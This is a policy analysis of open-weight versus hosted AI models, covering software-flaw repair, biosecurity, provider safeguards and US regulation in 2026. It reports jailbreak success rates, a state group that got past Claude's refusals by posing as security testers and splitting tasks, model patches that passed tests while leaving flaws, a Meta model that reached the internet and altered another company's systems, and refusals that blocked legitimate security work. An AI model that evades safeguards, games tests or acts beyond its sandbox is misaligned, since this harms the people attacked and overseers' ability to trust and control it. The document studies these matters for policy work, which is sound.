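Public weights are also less useful to anyone who can't run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so a small hospital or a lone criminal would probably have to rent access from a hosting company. A small defender may therefore still depend on a provider, though it can choose among several.

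### Why faster discovery is not enough

Suppose defenders find 50 flaws a week in widely used software, attackers learn of each one immediately, and each repair takes four weeks. Attackers then know of 200 unrepaired flaws at any time (50 × 4). If a new open model doubles the rate of discovery and repairs still take four weeks, the number rises to 400.

However, any given model can find only a limited number of flaws in existing software. If that number is 2,600, defenders will find them all in a year at the old rate and in six months at the new one. Each flaw still stays open for four weeks after it is found, so the total exposure is 10,400 flaw-weeks in both cases, where one flaw-week is one known flaw left open for one week.

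| Flaws found per week | Repair | Most flaws open at once | Total exposure (flaw-weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 weeks each | 200 | 10,400 |
| 100 | 4 weeks each | 400 | 10,400 |
| 100 | 2 weeks each | 200 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 4 weeks each, but programmers can start only 50 repairs a week | 1,500 | 44,200 |

With faster discovery, attackers run out of flaws sooner, but total exposure falls only if repair also gets faster. If the software's maintainers can't keep up, faster discovery makes exposure much worse. In the last row, half of each week's new flaws join a queue, and the average flaw waits 13 weeks before anyone starts to repair it.

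The example is pessimistic in one respect, because security researchers usually report a flaw privately and wait up to 90 days before publishing it. If attackers don't learn of the flaw during that time, finding it early helps defenders without helping attackers. Defenders therefore need a head start, since attackers can run the same search once the weights are public. But the example is optimistic in treating the number of flaws as fixed, because programmers keep writing new code and better models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

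Early results from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for security work, suggest that repair is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company had disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but that figure probably excludes the many not yet repaired. Companies working on their own code did better, using another Claude model to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

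About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public record listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, still under 2% of the findings. Most of the delay came before repair, because people had to check each finding first. Only about a tenth had reached a maintainer. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but the totals come from Anthropic.

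Pesoli and colleagues explain why making flaws easier to find changes so little by itself. Someone still has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, work out how serious it is, prepare a repair, and then review and ship it. AI has made initial reports very easy to produce, so maintainers receive more of them, including more bad ones. Pesoli and colleagues still support open-weight models for defenders, who can't safely depend on a few companies for access, but they expect maintainers' time to be the scarce resource.

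AI may eventually speed up repairs too, but the results so far are mixed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two frontier models to repair six serious flaws under many conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program worked. Sometimes their code passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. The models dated from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may be better.

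### Attackers' use of the repair period

*The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a web page that collects figures from two security companies, shows that in 2018–19 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after its repair became available. By 2025 they were doing so seven days before. These averages probably cover only flaws that attackers used, so they make attackers look faster than they are across all flaws. Organisations, meanwhile, still took roughly 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws in their web applications. If 50 new flaws appeared each week, repair times that long would leave about 340 to 540 open at once.

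Fixing a flaw can help attackers. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone who compares the old and new versions can work out what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to do this with the Firefox browser, producing working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The model relied on the same public code that lets many people examine Firefox. Mozilla could reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, whether the attacker's model was open or closed.

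In October 2026 a wave of critical flaws became public, which some people called "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI and had signed the letter under its name, saw it as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. But defenders often find the flaws that get published, so the wave could reflect more work by defenders as well as growing danger. It also doesn't show how much open models contributed compared with hosted ones.

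The overall balance between attackers and defenders therefore remains uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that defenders in critical industries need reliable tools, whereas attackers can tolerate mistakes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Attackers seem more likely to have the advantage when a release gives the public a substantially new hacking ability, because they can use it within days and many repairs take weeks. Defenders could still gain the advantage over several years if they fix old flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

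### Why biology is different

The signatories' argument about defenders concerns hacking, and they don't mention biology. Their reasoning doesn't carry over easily to biology, which mostly lacks an equivalent of the software patch. Once a programmer has repaired a flaw, anyone can copy the repair at almost no cost, and nobody can use that flaw against an updated computer again.

If a model helped someone find a way to make a virus more dangerous, publishing the discovery would not make people immune. Scientists would have to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people. Finding dangerous viruses also doesn't reduce the threat in the way that repairing software reduces a limited stock of flaws. Each virus stays dangerous until there is a defence, so a longer list of them could help attackers more than defenders.

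Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to accelerate Covid vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. That took about 11 months, which is extraordinarily fast for a vaccine but much slower than the four-week repair in the software example. Vaccinating most people took longer still. AI could shorten the design stage, but it would do less to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery.

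Some defences don't depend on knowing the virus in advance. Governments can monitor sewage for new diseases, improve ventilation, stockpile masks and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These measures would help against many attacks, and a government could start on them before any dangerous model existed. But each needs equipment and staff in many places, so nobody can set them up in the few months it takes open models to catch up with closed ones.

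Amodei's argument depends on a model being able to help people make such a weapon from easily obtained materials, but he writes only that sufficiently capable models may be able to do this. An attacker also needs laboratory skill, the area where the modified gpt-oss did worst in OpenAI's tests. Still, a mistake would be far more serious than in most cases of hacking and could not be repaired quickly.

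Defenders also need open weights less in biology than in cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has software to protect, so a provider can't easily identify and approve all the defenders. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines, and many already work under safety rules, so a provider could check them and give them hosted access to the sensitive abilities. A regulator could reasonably let a developer publish a model with strong hacking skills after defenders have had some months to use it, but not one that gives novices serious help with biological weapons.

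## Wide access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos with some abilities held back

A company that keeps a model's weights private can offer the same model to different people with different abilities switched on. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model, and they differ only in their safeguards. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra widely but kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for selected testers. A developer that releases open weights can't divide its users this way, because everyone who downloads the weights gets all of the model's abilities.

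### The layers, from terms of use to vetted tiers

The first safeguard on a hosted service is its terms of use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, even for Anthropic's most trusted customers. Terms don't stop anyone who is willing to lie, but they give the provider clear grounds for closing an account.

The developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Users try to get around these refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or persuade the model to ignore its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe biology requests, the refusal rate rose from about 10% to 98%. The comparison slightly favors Astra because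 OpenAI had generated the prompts specifically to beat earlier models. Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the hacking jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

Filters on requests and answers are meant to catch what gets past the refusals. OpenAI's filters work in two steps. A fast program scans every conversation for biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower model, trained to apply OpenAI's safety rules, then reads the conversations it picks out and blocks any answer in a forbidden category. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it.

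Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that had tested gpt-oss, also tested Astra with its safeguards on. The safeguards blocked 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should block, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests blocked also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

A patient user can split an attack into steps that each look innocent and spread them over several conversations. Account monitoring therefore tracks what a customer does over time, such as repeatedly trying to chain software flaws together. OpenAI can respond with measures ranging from closer monitoring to a ban. It also trained Astra with a second, more cautious set of refusals, which it can switch on for a suspicious account. These controls are weaker when thousands of people use an app built on Astra through a single company's account, because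 OpenAI can act against one of them only if the company labels its traffic by user.

Identity checks tie an account to a real person or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned user to return with a new email address. Anthropic asks individuals who want fewer restrictions for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. An attacker could still break into an approved user's account, so OpenAI makes individuals turn on extra account security before they can use its models with reduced safeguards.

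With those checks in place, a provider can sort users into tiers and relax the filters for people with a legitimate need. OpenAI and Anthropic changed this part of the system more than any other during 2026.

### OpenAI's release of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

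OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it ran more tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Leading American models had averaged 76% on it in July. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 more recent flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

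The security company Irregular also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the two companies tested different targets, though they make the "Critical" label look more cautious than OpenAI's own tests do.

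OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Wider access for that work was to follow through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. OpenAI had divided the programme into two tiers in August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security testing.

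The system card gives the share of security tasks that each model completed with and without Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Astra, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker to test defences | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

On both tasks, the public version of Astra completed slightly less than the public version of its weaker predecessor. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of hacking requests outside the tier's purpose.

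These figures mostly describe people who ask openly, but a skilled attacker would use jailbreaks. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company then added defences against them. Four outside firms found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI expects some jailbreaks will always exist, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. One part of its search took about 200,000 chip-hours, which few attackers could match, though an attacker needs only one working jailbreak.

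Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI had acknowledged the limits would also stop some businesses and public agencies from fixing their own weaknesses. OpenAI planned to reduce this problem by expanding access through Daybreak Blue. By the end of November, however, its terms gave Blue users reduced refusals on Astra only if their organisation also had approval for Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself, and individuals couldn't apply for Red. An independent researcher with Blue therefore got the same safeguards on Astra as the general public, and reduced refusals only on less capable models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

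### Anthropic's restricted releases of Mythos

Anthropic began with much tighter limits and did not plan to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

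On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and did not know of any other developer having built.

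A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic probably did so by settling for blunter safeguards. On 2 June it had said the challenge was to make them both strong and precise, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Fable 5 avoided much of that problem by passing risky questions about hacking and biology from both groups to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too.

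In August Anthropic found a way to share some of Mythos 5's abilities without giving people direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the danger is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, so the company's scanning product, Claude Security, runs Mythos 5 in the background. Customers submit their own code and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack. This protects against misuse better than refusals do, because customers can't converse with the model to try to jailbreak it. But it doesn't help people whose job is to test whether an attack would succeed.

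In October Anthropic opened direct access to many more people, through three tiers:

| Tier | What users may do | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Respond to break-ins, analyse malicious software, confirm flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Carry out authorised test attacks and develop attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
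| Specialized Access | Test critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

The conditions get stricter with each tier. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use, and must provide evidence such as professional certificates or a recent test report. The US government helps review every new application for Specialized Access, the tier Anthropic moved its original partners to.

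In April only about 50 organisations had Mythos. By December an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for Mythos 5.2 and expect an answer in two days. The price had also fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens. An individual could therefore get access to the newest model for defensive work more easily at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though Anthropic had started with the stricter policy.

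### Recorded misuse of hosted models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators told Claude they worked for a security company testing defences, and broke the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, although it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

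Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and warned the organisations affected. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets. The model's refusals had failed, and Anthropic stopped the campaign by investigating the accounts. An identity check might have exposed the false story about a security company earlier, but a state could set up a real company as a front.

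On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record, 2026). OpenAI said the Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that they passed off as leaks, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators wrote as seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or reprinted nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media seemed to get little attention.

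The bans could not undo what the operators had already published. Propaganda is hard to filter because a forged memo or a biased article can look like ordinary writing. These texts were harmful mainly because the people publishing them used false identities, which a filter on requests and answers can't check.

In each of these cases, the provider ended the group's access after some harm had occurred. But the public knows about them because the companies chose to disclose them, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other cases they missed. A banned group can also switch to an open-weight model. This mattered more after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because open models in 2025 were much weaker at hacking.

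### Why an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent users

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It therefore flags 90 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones (0.1% of 999,900), so a flagged user has only about an 8% chance of being malicious (90 out of 1,090). Even an accurate monitor makes many mistakes here because there are nearly 10,000 innocent users for each malicious one.

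A second check can help a great deal. In this example, it also recognises 90% of the malicious users it sees, and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones:

| | Malicious users | Innocent users | Chance that a flagged user is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| Still flagged after a second check | 81 | About 10 | 89% |

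With the second check, nine more culprits escape, for a total of 19. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both look at the same text, they may make the same errors, so a useful second check needs new information, such as the user's identity or employer. At half an hour per flagged account, the review would take staff 545 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of one person's time.

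The mistakes also wouldn't be spread evenly. Security researchers and attackers use similar words and tools, so if 10,000 of the users work in security, they might receive 900 of the 1,000 false flags. That would be 9% of the security workers, but only about 0.01% of the other innocent users. A provider that banned everyone its monitor flagged would mainly be banning defenders. It makes more sense to respond to a flag with tighter filters or a request for identification, and to ban someone only after a further check.

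### What these controls cost

Monitoring requires a provider to read, or let software read, what its customers write. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, and people may review conversations that its software flags. Some customers, such as hospitals or law firms, may have promised to keep records under their own control. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data themselves while its software checks it there, but in early December that option was not yet generally available. Until it is, some customers have exemptions, which protect their privacy but leave Anthropic with less data to examine if something goes wrong.

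People who work in security often run into refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August. When the writer of a security newsletter, AppSec Santa (2026), asked Claude Code to explain malware that targeted Claude Code, it refused and referred the writer to the verification programme. Such programmes help, but a volunteer who finds something suspicious may not want to send a company their passport before asking about it.

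Access is less dependable for users outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the American order which led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country. Even in ordinary times, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. The concern is reasonable for a company in an authoritarian state, but an honest company there can do nothing to remove it. Because the American government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, a European team that tests power grids needs approval from a foreign government as well as a foreign company.

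The providers also gain power over the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as the industry's "kingmakers". A security company without the best model may lose customers to one that has it. Anthropic has its own interest in who gets access, because it sells Claude Security. In August that product was running on Mythos 5, when only partners Anthropic had chosen could start building the model into their products. In October Anthropic was still not reviewing applications from other companies for products that customers use themselves. By December it accepted applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model. Caution could explain this order, but competitors have no way to check whether it does.

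Two years earlier, Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, had asked developers to publish how they decide who gets which kind of access. They noted that OpenAI mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties in its framework but didn't define the term. Anthropic's lists of accepted evidence now address much of that criticism. But Anthropic can still reject applicants who meet the listed requirements, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Under its published procedure, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days but can't appeal to anyone outside the company.

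### Which layers a law could require

Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the checks that banks make on their customers. The comparison is useful, but American law requires banks to make those checks, whereas AI companies mostly designed their own. A law that only required companies to follow their own policies would achieve little if the policies were vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores were low partly because phrases like "may consider" left the companies free to decide later.

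Some of the layers suit a general legal duty better than others:

| Layer | Could a law require it of every hosted provider? |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | Yes, along with a duty to act on serious violations |
| Trained refusals | No, because many hosts run models that someone else trained |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, if the model has dangerous abilities |
| Account monitoring | Yes, for the same models, with a limit on how long the provider keeps data |
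| Identity checks | Only for customers who get reduced safeguards |
| Tiers for vetted users | No, but a provider that has them should follow fair procedures |

Filters and account monitoring matter most because any host can run them, including a company that rents out access to an open-weight model. A host of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the British hacking tests, could add a filter without changing the model's weights. The law should specify the required result and let providers choose the method, since OpenAI's technique of monitoring a model's internal activity has to be adapted to each new model. The law should also require providers to measure how many harmless requests they block. Otherwise, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse everything that looks like security work.

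Requiring photo ID from every user would be a mistake. It would end anonymous use for a million people to hinder 100, and the most capable of those 100 could obtain false papers or use a front company. Asking for ID only from users who want reduced safeguards affects far fewer people, and they get something in return.

It is harder to settle who should decide which users qualify. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and the evidence required for each. This would remove the provider's conflict of interest, but it could be slow, and a government might favour its own country's companies. A more modest rule would leave the first decision with the provider but require it to publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons for a refusal. Applicants could appeal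 to an independent reviewer. Courts criticised the encryption licences of the 1990s for lacking similar protections.

A regulator could enforce the duty to filter fairly easily by opening ordinary accounts and sending harmful and harmless test requests without telling the provider. Account monitoring is harder to check from outside, because a test account may not behave like a real attacker. To check it, the regulator would need the right to inspect records of past investigations, and providers would have to report serious misuse when they find it.

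## American review of new models and the bills in Congress

At the end of 2026, no federal law required an American developer to test a frontier model before releasing it. The government relied on voluntary reviews and, in one case, export controls. Members of Congress had proposed stricter rules, and a few states had passed their own. Most of these measures suit hosted models better than open-weight ones.

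### The June order and the forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It told officials to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The order states that it does not require a licence or approval before release.

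The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies but may never learn exactly why. Under the order, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

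Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter without writing a general rule first. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

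Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The description seems fair, because a company can decline a voluntary review but now knows that the Commerce Department can stop its sales by letter.

The same letter would have achieved little against published weights, because Anthropic could not have switched them off and American export rules generally don't cover software that is already public. The government's strongest tool therefore applied to the companies that still had the most control over their models.

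### Why the August framework leaves out open models

On 4 August White House officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies on the framework that the June order had called for. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the models stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses them and limited access even for the developer's employees.

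The framework does not cover open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. The administration decided not to publish the document, so the public knows its terms and the reasons for them only from people who saw it or attended meetings about it.

One explanation for why the framework leaves out open models is that it depends on developers wanting a good relationship with the American government, and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The administration was separately considering other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions. But this explanation doesn't cover American open models, which the framework also leaves out even though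 their developers could cooperate as easily as OpenAI.

Lobbying probably explains more of the decision to exclude open-weight models from the review. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

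A third argument for the exclusion is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, for example by distilling it. This reply is weak because distillation takes effort and usually produces a less capable copy. A better reply is that the government can test an open model without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to measure the capabilities an attacker would get.

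Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a vendor's mistake, and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework, publishing them could exempt the model from a review that a hosted version might have faced.

Some developers of open models also disliked the exclusion. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and publishing the framework would at least settle this. Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document was still changing. National security could justify hiding the hacking test,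 but it is hard to see why it would justify hiding the rules on who takes part.

Officials told companies in August that they might add open models to the framework later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. In October, Conner still listed the framework's coverage as an unanswered question. The administration had announced no change by early December, so the exclusion of open models apparently still stood.

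### An industry body on the model of finance

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed that a standards body test frontier models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government oversight. As Clark describes the plan, the body would develop tests with federal agencies and national laboratories, and decide which models count as frontier. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Formal rules would follow once the tests had proved reliable.

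Such a body might hire experts faster than a government agency can, and could update its tests without waiting for Congress. But FINRA has power over stockbrokers because the law generally requires them to join before they can deal with the public. Until AI developers face a similar requirement, those with the most reason to avoid a test can choose not to join. A body that depends on the large closed companies for money and expertise might also write tests that suit hosted models. It would need independent members and a clear account of what developers of open weights must show.

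### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed of the bills, with four other sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The duties then increase with the developer's size over the previous three years:

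| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess its risk controls at least every six months |

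*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute published that month, estimates that about five companies would be in the top group. (*Congress moves at tech pace* also praises the bill for covering companies that spend heavily before they have much revenue.)

The compute threshold would miss some important open models. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. Even if each chip had performed 10^15 operations per second, roughly its theoretical maximum for standard training, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24, about a thirteenth of the threshold. Under the bill, OpenAI could have published the model without giving the government anything. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't respond if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

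For models above the threshold, the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a change in how a developer offers a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that already hosts a model would therefore have to publish another report when it releases the weights. However, only large developers must have a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, so a smaller developer's report might have no assessments to include.

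Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must have one of certain causes, such as the model helping with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Information from the model doesn't count if people can find much the same information somewhere other than an AI model. This sets a fixed baseline, which gpt-oss lacked, because a developer can't excuse dangerous information by pointing to another open model that also provides it.

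But the wording isn't entirely consistent. The bill counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available. Congress could close this gap by adding a sentence.

### How the government could stop a release

The bill's main power is in Section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending one. An order could apply to particular users or "channels of access". The Secretary could therefore let a company host a model but forbid it to publish the weights, which is often the most sensible response to a dangerous model.

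The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. After receiving the order, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the government must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by finding again that the danger exists. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations can also lead to prison.

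These powers could stop a planned release within a day, but only if the Secretary knows about the plan. The developer can publish its report at the same time as the model. If Moonshot had been subject to the bill, it could have released Kimi K3's weights and its second report together on 27 July, and an order the next day would have been too late.

Large developers would have to send the government summaries, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. A licensed organisation would also watch the largest companies. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that no similar early warning would cover the other companies, and that the officials receiving incident reports would have no power to demand further documents.

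Section 8 would also bar any official, including the President, from using another law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that received a letter like Anthropic's could ask a court to declare the letter unenforceable. This would protect companies from sudden and unexplained orders, although the government could try to avoid the ban by giving another reason, such as espionage.

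### Approval before release

The July bill would let developers release a model unless the government intervened. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The newsletter Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the act would instead require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

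Under an approval system, the agency would decide while a developer could still withhold its weights. The developer would also have to produce the evidence, which makes sense because it knows more about its model than any official does. But the system would depend heavily on its criteria, and requiring proof that nobody could make a model dangerous would again amount to a ban on publishing frontier weights. The agency would have to state how much added risk it accepts and the baseline it uses for comparison.

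Approval also creates a bottleneck. Suppose an agency has enough staff for 20 full reviews a year but receives 30 applications a year. After two years, 20 developers will be waiting, and the last of them will wait a year even if no one else applies. Large companies can sell other products in the meantime, but a start-up may run out of money. A deadline would help if Congress also paid for enough reviewers to meet it. Otherwise the agency would have to approve models it hadn't properly examined or refuse them for lack of time.

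### Who pays for the damage

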